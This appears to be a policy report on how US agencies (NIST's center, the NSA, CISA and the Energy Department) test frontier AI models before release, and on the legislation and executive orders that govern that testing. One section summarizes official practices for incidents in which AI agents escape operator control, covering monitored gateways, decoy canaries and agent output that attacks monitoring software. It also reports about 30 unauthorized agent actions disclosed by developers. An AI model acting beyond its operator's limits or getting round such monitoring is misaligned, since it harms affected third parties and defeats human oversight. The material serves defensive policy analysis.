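The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), also called NSM-25, divided the testing between the center and its partners. Biden signed it on October 24, 2024, and Trump rescinded it in June 2026.

Under the memorandum, the center was developers' main government contact for voluntary testing. It would lead unclassified tests of models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The NSA would run classified tests of models' hacking ability. The Energy Department would lead all nuclear testing of models, both classified and unclassified, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads.

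Biden told the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the center to first draw up a plan for classified tests of AI for chemical and biological dangers, rather than putting one agency in charge of them. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and another country might mistake secret American tests for work on such weapons, so the plan had to consider how to prevent that mistake.

The main deadlines for testing were:

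| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (February 21, 2025) | NSA | Be able to run fast classified tests of hacking ability |
| 120 days (February 21, 2025) | Energy | Seek a similar ability for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 days (April 22, 2025) | The center | Test at least two frontier models before release, issue guidance to developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks |
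| 180 days (April 22, 2025) | Energy | Complete first nuclear tests of a frontier model, within 30 days of getting it |
| 210 days (May 22, 2025) | Energy, Homeland Security and the center | Plan classified chemical and biological tests |
| 270 days (July 21, 2025) | The center and Energy | Send the president the first of their annual reports |
| 270 days (July 21, 2025) | Energy | Start a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests |

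Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so Trump's officials inherited all of these deadlines. Outsiders can check compliance with only a few of them. The center has published two tests of American models that were unreleased when it tested them, but only the test of OpenAI's o1 clearly counts toward the required two. The other was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two days before Biden signed. The center has since tested other unreleased models, though NIST has not said when. Neither the center nor the Energy Department seems to have published a report to the president, and parts of any such report would probably be classified.

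Biden also required agencies to send the center the results of their own AI safety tests within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency decided that a model could seriously endanger the public, it would tell the developer mainly through the center. These duties would have given a small civilian office an overview of the whole government's safety testing. But the center had no part in judging AI systems for use by the military or the intelligence agencies, which would judge those systems themselves.

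### The agreement with the Energy Department

Commerce and Energy agreed on how to share the work before Biden signed his memorandum. NIST's director was the last official to sign their agreement, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), on August 22, 2024. The two departments announced it in late October, six days after Biden signed his.

Under this agreement, Energy leads the nuclear and radiological tests and also carries out chemical and biological ones, both classified and unclassified. Commerce leads unclassified tests for other dangers, including loss of human control over a model. It also negotiates with developers for access on behalf of both departments, so a company doesn't have to make separate arrangements with nuclear weapons officials. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) named classified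 tests of chemical and biological risks as a main focus, so the two departments had started on the area that Biden's memorandum left least settled.

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, and the department also had secure cloud systems for classified tests. But the agreement creates no legal obligations and transfers no money or staff. Each department pays its own costs, and either can leave with 30 days' notice. Energy promised only its "best effort within existing processes" when the center asks for computing time. The agreement expires in August 2029 unless the departments renew it.

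NIST announced another agreement with the Department of Energy in August 2026, but it concerns the use of AI in science and industry. One of the projects NIST will contribute aims to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The announcement does not mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The center created a wider partnership on November 20, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* explains that TRAINS stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security and that the center chairs the group. The first members were:

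- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. It covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. NIST has not said which agency leads each field, but the agreement with the Department of Energy makes that department the lead on nuclear risks. The NSA and CISA are the obvious choices for cyber.

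Outside evaluators join tests through the center and, according to NIST, regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A biologist at a national laboratory, for example, could write test questions or grade the answers. If the questions are secret, the laboratory can run the model on its own secure computers, which the developers' agreements allow.

The taskforce was also supposed to develop new tests, assess risks jointly and hold red-team exercises, but no report under its name seems to be public. The nearest thing may be the center's evaluation of o1, which appeared a month after the taskforce began and drew on specialists from other agencies. The larger membership shows that agencies want to take part, but joining takes little effort, and membership doesn't show how many hours their specialists spend on tests.

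### The joint practices of October 2026

The center, the NSA and CISA have worked together more visibly on how to respond when an AI agent escapes its operator's control, a subject they can discuss in public. Trump had directed NIST in his 2025 AI Action Plan to add AI to existing advice on handling incidents. More than 400 people joined a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The three agencies published ten voluntary practices on October 16.

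The National Law Review explains the main new term, "SI control incident", as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target. If an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid on a web page, the agencies don't count it as a control incident, because the agent acted on someone's instructions.

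Before a test, operators should give agents only the access they need and send permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also assume that agents will often find mistakes in the setup. During the test, they can plant "canaries", decoys that no agent should touch and that set off an alarm if one does. Operators should test the monitoring software too, since an agent's output may contain an attack on it.

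After an incident, operators should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and keep the evidence, including the model's weights. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. They should tell anyone whose systems the agents compromised, and are asked to report control incidents and near misses to the center and the NSA.

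CISA said the practices were especially relevant to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers often give the center such models, so its own tests carry the same risk. The NSA's knowledge of how intruders hide in networks is useful here. The agencies could publish the advice because it describes general defenses and doesn't reveal what a particular model can do.

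An executive at the security company Mitiga objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices are written for the laboratories and not for the victims. By the executive's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party. The objection is partly fair, because the agencies ask operators to notify victims but give victims little advice about protecting themselves. OpenAI reportedly took 84 days to notify Australia after one breach. The document is voluntary, so a developer that took that long in the future would face no penalty under it.

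### What partners can and cannot provide

The partners give the center expertise and facilities that it could hardly afford itself, but they also need the center's experienced AI testers. The security think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. A weapons scientist who types in ten plain questions may conclude that a model is harmless, while an experienced AI tester could get much more out of it by giving it software tools and several attempts. Even if Congress moved the testing to Energy's laboratories, somebody there would need these skills.

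However, the center cannot decide how much priority its partners give its work. The laboratories also need their scientists and supercomputers for their own work, such as simulating warheads. If that work becomes urgent, the center has no contract to hold them to. The Economy Act of 1932 lets agencies pay each other for services, so the center could try to buy guaranteed time if its small budget allowed.

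Timing is another problem. In 2024 Biden gave the Energy Department up to 30 days after receiving a model to complete its first tests for nuclear risks. If a developer shares a model three weeks before release and moving it to a secure laboratory takes a week, a laboratory that needs the full 30 days will finish 16 days after the public gets the model. Faster tests are possible, especially automated ones, but the center can't make a partner run them first.

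Secrecy also limits what the center can learn from a partner's results. Under the 2024 agreement, Energy shares classified conclusions when it considers this necessary and appropriate, with Commerce staff who have clearances and a "need to know". Center staff who see only a conclusion can't check how the laboratory reached it. NIST had a similar problem when it relied on the NSA's advice about encryption.

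The developer may learn even less. If the laboratory can say only that the model's answers on a certain subject are too dangerous, the company's engineers may block some of those answers and miss others. Giving a few engineers security clearances would help. Otherwise, the laboratory can retest the repaired model with the same secret questions and report whether it improved, but the developer must wait for the retest.

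Finally, the center can't publish a partner's classified information without permission. The partners also have less reason than NIST to publish even harmless details, such as which model they tested and when, because their work rarely depends on outsiders being able to check it.

### What remains of the 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. Shaw (2025) had pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could do this on his first day in office, but he did it more than 16 months into his term.

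The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gave two main reasons. It said Biden's memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and had made the military dependent on single suppliers. Neither is an objection to how Biden divided the testing of dangerous abilities. Trump's memorandum is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. He addressed it to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary, and the text does not mention NIST or the center.

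Most of the partnerships can continue because they have a basis other than a presidential order. The center is still industry's main contact because Lutnick gave it that role in 2025, and it can convene the TRAINS Taskforce without an order. The agreement with the Department of Energy rests on laws about the two departments, and neither seems to have announced that it is leaving.

The duties that Biden imposed on the center's partner agencies have ended. Agencies no longer have to send the center their test results within 30 days, and the Energy Department no longer has to report to the president each year on its tests of AI for nuclear risks. They may still do so voluntarily, or under instructions that are not public. Trump's memorandum called for a classified annex, which could assign some of the same work.

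In the public text, Trump gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3, 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Within 90 days, officials also had to plan secure computing facilities, including an AI "test range" if Congress provided the money. These measures seem mainly for systems the government will use itself, but the facilities could also help test models for dangers to the public.

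Trump also told the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form their own partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, and the agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A developer that once had a single main contact for testing may now hear from several agencies, including the NSA. Three days before giving these instructions, Trump had put the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as dangerous in cyber.

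## Why did the 2026 order put the NSA in charge of cyber benchmarks?

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second system for testing frontier models before release, alongside the center's agreements with developers. The new system covers only hacking ability, and the NSA has the leading role. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives no reason for choosing the NSA over NIST, and the administration does not seem to have published one since. The likely reasons have to be inferred from the order's text and the events of that spring.

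### What section 3 does

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system. They were the Treasury Secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of CISA. They had to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures how well models can hack, choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers.

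Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. The early release is meant to let organizations such as power companies use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The 30-day limit applies to the period before this release to partners, though news reports often describe it as the period before public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks, the government would get the model 44 days before the public.

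The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Defense Department. The wording is ambiguous about what the director determines. Read strictly, it lets the director decide where the threshold lies, because the sentence follows a clause about choosing the threshold. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, and the law firm Ropes & Gray both take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The difference matters less than it seems, because whoever controls a secret test and its threshold largely controls the results.

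The order gives NIST a minor role. The three officials must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, along with several White House officials. The NSA's director must consult a shorter list of people before making the determination, and Commerce is not on it. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* named NIST among the agencies that would create both the framework and the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service listed it as a developer of the framework but not of the benchmark. The order's text supports neither description, because an agency that must be consulted can comment on a draft, but the drafters can ignore its comments. NIST may still have done more than the order required, since its center already works with the NSA on cyber tests.

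The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section therefore gave the NSA no more power to compel developers than NIST has, and a company can refuse to take part and still release its model. But the clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. They keep their powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic ten days later.

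### From Mythos to the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity, and gave access only to selected organizations. Governments, banks and utilities worried about what would happen when criminals had a similar model, as Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Late that month the Office of the National Cyber Director met with technology companies and trade groups. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy. So at least some officials already wanted a defense agency to lead this testing.

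The Washington Post reported in May that the spy agencies and Commerce disagreed about who should test models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described the plans for the order as a sign that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies. When NIST announced new agreements with developers that month, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that its center had too few technical staff and too little computing power for rigorous testing. These shortages may have counted against NIST, although more funding for the center would also have fixed them.

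An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump called off a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation, and the version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because laboratories could fit the review into their other preparations for a release. He said lawyers had told him these were calendar days, not business days.

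Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version. The order contains no such limit, and the effect of one would depend on how the NSA applied it. If the threshold rises with each generation of models, a model that only matches its competitors will escape review, even if all of them are dangerous. If the threshold is fixed, every new frontier model will eventually exceed it, and the NSA will have to review them all or choose among them. Outsiders don't know which kind of threshold the government adopted.

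Later in June, the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported on tests that Anthropic had carried out with intelligence agencies. An unnamed US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told a hearing on June 11 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". That is a stronger claim, because a model can find a flaw without being able to exploit it. Neither Warner nor the official said when the tests took place, so the results may have come too late to influence the order. NIST could not have run such a test itself, because it has no comparable networks.

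### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies whose models the government wanted to test, had reviewed a draft.

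That month the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the same day that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so testing it before release matters more. The White House may have wanted to spare smaller developers the delay, or may have thought that early access for trusted partners made little sense for models that everyone would soon have.

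At the end of August, it was still unclear whether the program had started. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", but he didn't say whether any company had provided an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A few days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and found the process "productive". He also mentioned working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", so the center may have done some of the testing. CBS News noted on September 10 that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had asked the White House to release the framework.

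Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October how much the industry had influenced the framework. A week later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that might help explain why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, but no public evidence connects the two.

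As of early December, the framework still does not seem to be public. On December 3, administration officials met six AI companies to set dates for carrying out a separate voluntary accord from September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention the June order. Congress may get the framework before the public does. Lau and colleagues described the Democrats who will chair its committees from January as eager to investigate the White House's ties with industry. A committee could subpoena the framework, and the administration could not refuse by saying it is classified, because it isn't, though it might find other grounds.

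### The case for the NSA

The strongest reason for choosing the NSA is that it knows how skilled attackers work. Its AI Security Center, which ExecutiveGov now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center, also studies the models themselves. In May the center became the main source of expertise for a task force on running commercial models on highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A benchmark written by the NSA's experts can include methods of attack that no public test contains. A model that has learned every published hacking puzzle from its training data could still fail on those, so its score would be a better measure of its real ability.

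Secrecy has advantages too. The test questions stay out of developers' training data, as NIST's face recognition photographs do. A developer that doesn't know the threshold also can't submit a version designed to score just below it. A public benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses in American systems the NSA fears most.

NIST publishes its face recognition methods and scores. The government could similarly keep its hacking tasks secret while publishing the skills they cover, the margin of error and the number of models above the threshold. But even the unclassified half of the system is private, and the reported halt to the center's own publications in June added to the secrecy. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised both subjects in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), noting that the reports of the halt came soon after the order.

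### Objections to the NSA's role

On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Suppose a faulty server setting makes a fifth of the hacking tasks impossible to solve. Every score would be too low, and a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. If the benchmark were public, researchers using it would probably notice and complain. The NSA's able staff might notice too, but they would be checking their own agency's work. NIST's center also writes and runs its own tests, but it doesn't decide whether a model belongs to an official category, and others can look for errors when it publishes its methods.

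The NSA also has its own uses for the models it judges. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants powerful hacking models for itself has some reason to set the threshold low, because more developers would then offer it early access. The order subjects the government's access to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, so a developer could insist that the NSA use its model only for testing. It is not public whether the final framework contains such a limit.

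Developers also complain that they may not know the standard in advance. Federal agencies usually publish a proposed standard and invite comments, but Ropes & Gray noted that companies would not get to comment on the classified criteria. The order requires officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all", because the NSA uses a benchmark that companies "can't see or contest". Breaking Defense (2026) also wrote that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight.

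The NSA can't run a benchmark on a model it doesn't have, so before release it normally needs the developer's cooperation even to decide whether the model is covered. After release, it can test the model like any other customer, and could label it as covered without the developer having agreed to anything. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but other officials might treat it as evidence that the model needs restricting.

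Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* contrasts the system with drug approvals and car safety, where the government publishes criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records. The comparison is a little unfair, because those regulators can keep a product off the market and the NSA cannot. It is fairer if developers don't feel free to refuse. Ropes & Gray expected companies that stayed out to face informal pressure, and the head of BIS had already hinted at such pressure in July. Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, developers are in effect applying for a license under rules they can't read. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the absence of mandatory licensing but warned that the order should not be used to punish companies for political reasons.

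Some security specialists think the secrecy will also hurt defenders. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, told Federal News Network that classified benchmarks and nondisclosure rules would delay getting the models to people who could use them to protect networks today. Trusted partners would get the models early, but most hospitals and small utilities would not be among those partners unless the government made an effort to include them. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that gathering details of many unreleased models in federal systems gives foreign spies a tempting target. It added that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear who will do the technical work on the benchmark.

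Foreign companies have another reason to be cautious. A French developer, for example, might struggle to explain to its own government why it gave an unreleased model to an American agency that intercepts foreign communications. NIST would be easier to accept because it has worked openly with foreign laboratories for decades.

Finally, the threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The center's agreements, with help from the Energy Department, remain the main federal route for testing such a model before release. A developer whose model is strong in both hacking and biology may therefore face two testing systems, with different rules and perhaps different deadlines.

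### Outside assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists wants to keep the system but change two parts of it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint some federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers do research for the government under long-term contracts and are usually run by universities or nonprofits. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services under FedRAMP.

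The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. All the candidates work for the Defense Department, and the NSA sponsors one of them, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that relies on the Pentagon for its next contract may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. It could still find ordinary technical mistakes, which neither side has much reason to hide. The federation concedes that assessors would add time and cost. If they spent a week on each model, they would use almost a quarter of the 30 days. They could save most of that time by checking the benchmark once or twice a year and examining only models that scored close to the threshold.

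The other change would give NIST a larger role by having it publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organization does. At present, a rural electricity company can't find out how to qualify, while a large software company can ask through its lobbyists. Early access is also commercially valuable, since a security firm that gets a model a month before its competitors can sell better protection. Writing such criteria would be familiar work for NIST, and they need not reveal how the NSA tests models.

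Both changes could make the system more credible without a new law, but neither would require a developer to submit a model. A company that thought its next model might exceed the threshold could still release it first and let the NSA test it afterwards.

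## Would the Energy Department's laboratories be a better home?

The Energy Department already leads the government's tests of AI models for nuclear risks, and ten of its laboratories belong to the taskforce the center convenes. Some members of Congress want the department to run much more of the testing, or all of it. The laboratories have the weapons scientists and secure computers that NIST must borrow.

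### What the laboratories have

The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to a 2024 Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. Many people at these three labs hold the department's "Q" clearance for nuclear secrets and work at guarded sites. Livermore also analyzes samples for the international organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

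The laboratories' supercomputers include two of the fastest in the world, El Capitan at Livermore and Frontier at Oak Ridge. Their power is less useful for testing AI models than for training them, because running a finished model takes far less computing. For testing, the department's computers for classified work matter more.

The department also has far more money. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $53.9 billion for it, including $32.8 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026). The NNSA request alone is more than 2,900 times the center's annual appropriation.

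Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a company, a university or a group of them employs the staff. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, for example, and the University of California helps run Los Alamos. The department decides what work it wants and pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, which usually depends partly on performance. It can choose another contractor when the contract ends, and most staff then keep their jobs under the new employer. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, which needed to recruit the best scientists quickly.

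The laboratories' staff are not federal employees, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A laboratory could pay an AI engineer more than NIST can, though probably less than a leading AI company. But federal rules reserve some decisions, such as whether to fine a company, for government officials, so a laboratory could test a model but department officials would have to decide what to do about the result.

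### The testbeds

Biden's 2023 order gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan AI testbeds, which are controlled setups for experiments, and tools for testing whether a model could help create nuclear, chemical or biological dangers. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists testbeds at seven laboratories, some with a single processor and others with hundreds of linked computers. Staff have used testbeds to attack AI models and look for flaws, and the department has systems for both open and classified work.

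However, the department had been building testbeds for decades, and many on its list are for testing new chips, including one that imitates brain cells. The number of testbeds is therefore weak evidence of how many people at the laboratories test chatbots for weapons knowledge.

A newer one, Stormbreaker, is closer to what the center does. Livermore and the department's energy-security office announced it in the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). An ordinary benchmark gives different models the same fixed tasks, but with Stormbreaker, testers can change one thing at a time, such as the agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails. A utility could find out, for instance, whether an agent that can handle one simulated grid fault can also handle five. Sandia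 is developing a similar project, STAISYS, which puts AI systems into simulated energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*.

### The nuclear classifier

The department's best-known work on AI safety is with Anthropic. In April 2024 the NNSA began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA seems to have published the results.

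After a year of testing, they started building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic described it in August 2025. It has to separate people who may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon from students, doctors and others with ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

The two sides could not simply exchange data, because the NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its customers' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs it could share with the company's staff, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The company then created more than 300 test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier labeled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated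 the process.

In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since its only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. Even a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have nearly a 10% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

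Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate matters. Given a million harmless conversations and 100 dangerous ones, the classifier would flag about 95 of the dangerous ones, but it would also flag 10,000 harmless ones if its false alarm rate were 1%.

Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, because events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, and a real weapons program would presumably be more careful.

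The project shows that the laboratories can work directly with a developer and turn secret knowledge into something its engineers can use. But it was slow, taking about 16 months from the first tests to the announcement, and in that time Anthropic moved from Claude 3 to Claude 4. The work was also voluntary, like the center's. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through an industry group, but those developers didn't have to adopt it.

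### Two Senate bills

In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin, who chaired the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly to expand the department's own AI work. The department would have set up at least eight research centers, hired and trained at least 500 researchers, and developed "best-in-class" models for science and national security.

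The bill also called for a program to evaluate AI risks. The department would have studied whether models could reveal classified information, help make weapons, write malicious software, deceive their operators or act against human intentions. It would have had to consult five officials, including the Commerce Secretary. But the bill did not require developers to take part, and it reserved no money for the risk program, although it guaranteed each research center at least $30 million a year. A smaller version, at $300 million a year, followed in September, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Congress passed neither bill.

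Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, went much further in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to establish a testing program and require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. Developers would also have to hand over the model's code, weights, training data and other details on request.

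Nobody could release such a model without meeting these duties, and the ban would cover open-weight releases as well as sales. Violators would be fined at least $1 million per day, with no maximum. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Someone who substantially modifies a large model for commercial use would also count as a developer. A company that heavily retrained a large open-weight model could therefore owe the government the same cooperation as the model's original developer. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of which models are covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

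The bill sets no safety standard that a model must pass. If the department found that a model could help design a nuclear weapon, the developer would receive a report but could apparently still release the model, as long as it had taken part in the program and provided what the department asked for. But the bill doesn't define taking part or give the department a deadline for finishing a test. The department might claim that a developer has to wait for the results, which would let it delay a release indefinitely without formally rejecting the model. Congress could prevent this by setting a time limit.

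The bill could also lead to stronger regulation. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, which could include nationalization. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" and noted that it provides no new money. The laboratories would have to pay for the tests with money from other work, at least at first.

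The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, where it had received no further action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That committee oversees the Commerce Department, while another oversees the Energy Department. Approving the bill would reduce the committee's influence over AI testing, which may be one reason for the delay.

### Moving the testers and compelling developers

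Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would move the main testing program to another department and require developers to take part. Other proposals show that these are separate choices. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill by Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would require testing at the Energy Department, but only for nuclear risks. It would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

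| Arrangement | Department | Would developers have to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| The center today | Commerce | No |
| Department of Energy AI Act, 2024 | Energy | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Energy | Yes |
| ATOMIC Act, 2026 | Energy, for nuclear risks | Yes, the largest ones |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Commerce | Yes |

Moving the center to Energy without changing the law on access would give it closer contact with weapons scientists, but a developer could still refuse to share a model. Requiring access while leaving the center at NIST would solve that problem, though it would weaken the argument that companies trust NIST because it can't compel them. The best argument for Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is that the government shouldn't need a developer's permission to test a dangerous model. That is a strong reason to require access, but not a reason to choose Energy over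 Commerce.

In 2026, some lawmakers on the House Science Committee discussed moving the center itself to the Energy, Defense or State department, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. They reasoned that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety, while Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The talks led to the study of relocation in the committee's 2026 bill, but Transformer did not expect the center to leave NIST soon.

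### The department's own interest in AI

The worry that Commerce promotes industry applies at least as strongly to Energy. In November 2025 Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI. Babin (2025), who chairs the House Science Committee, said it brings together the department's 17 laboratories with universities and industry. By October 2026 the mission's first-year group had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

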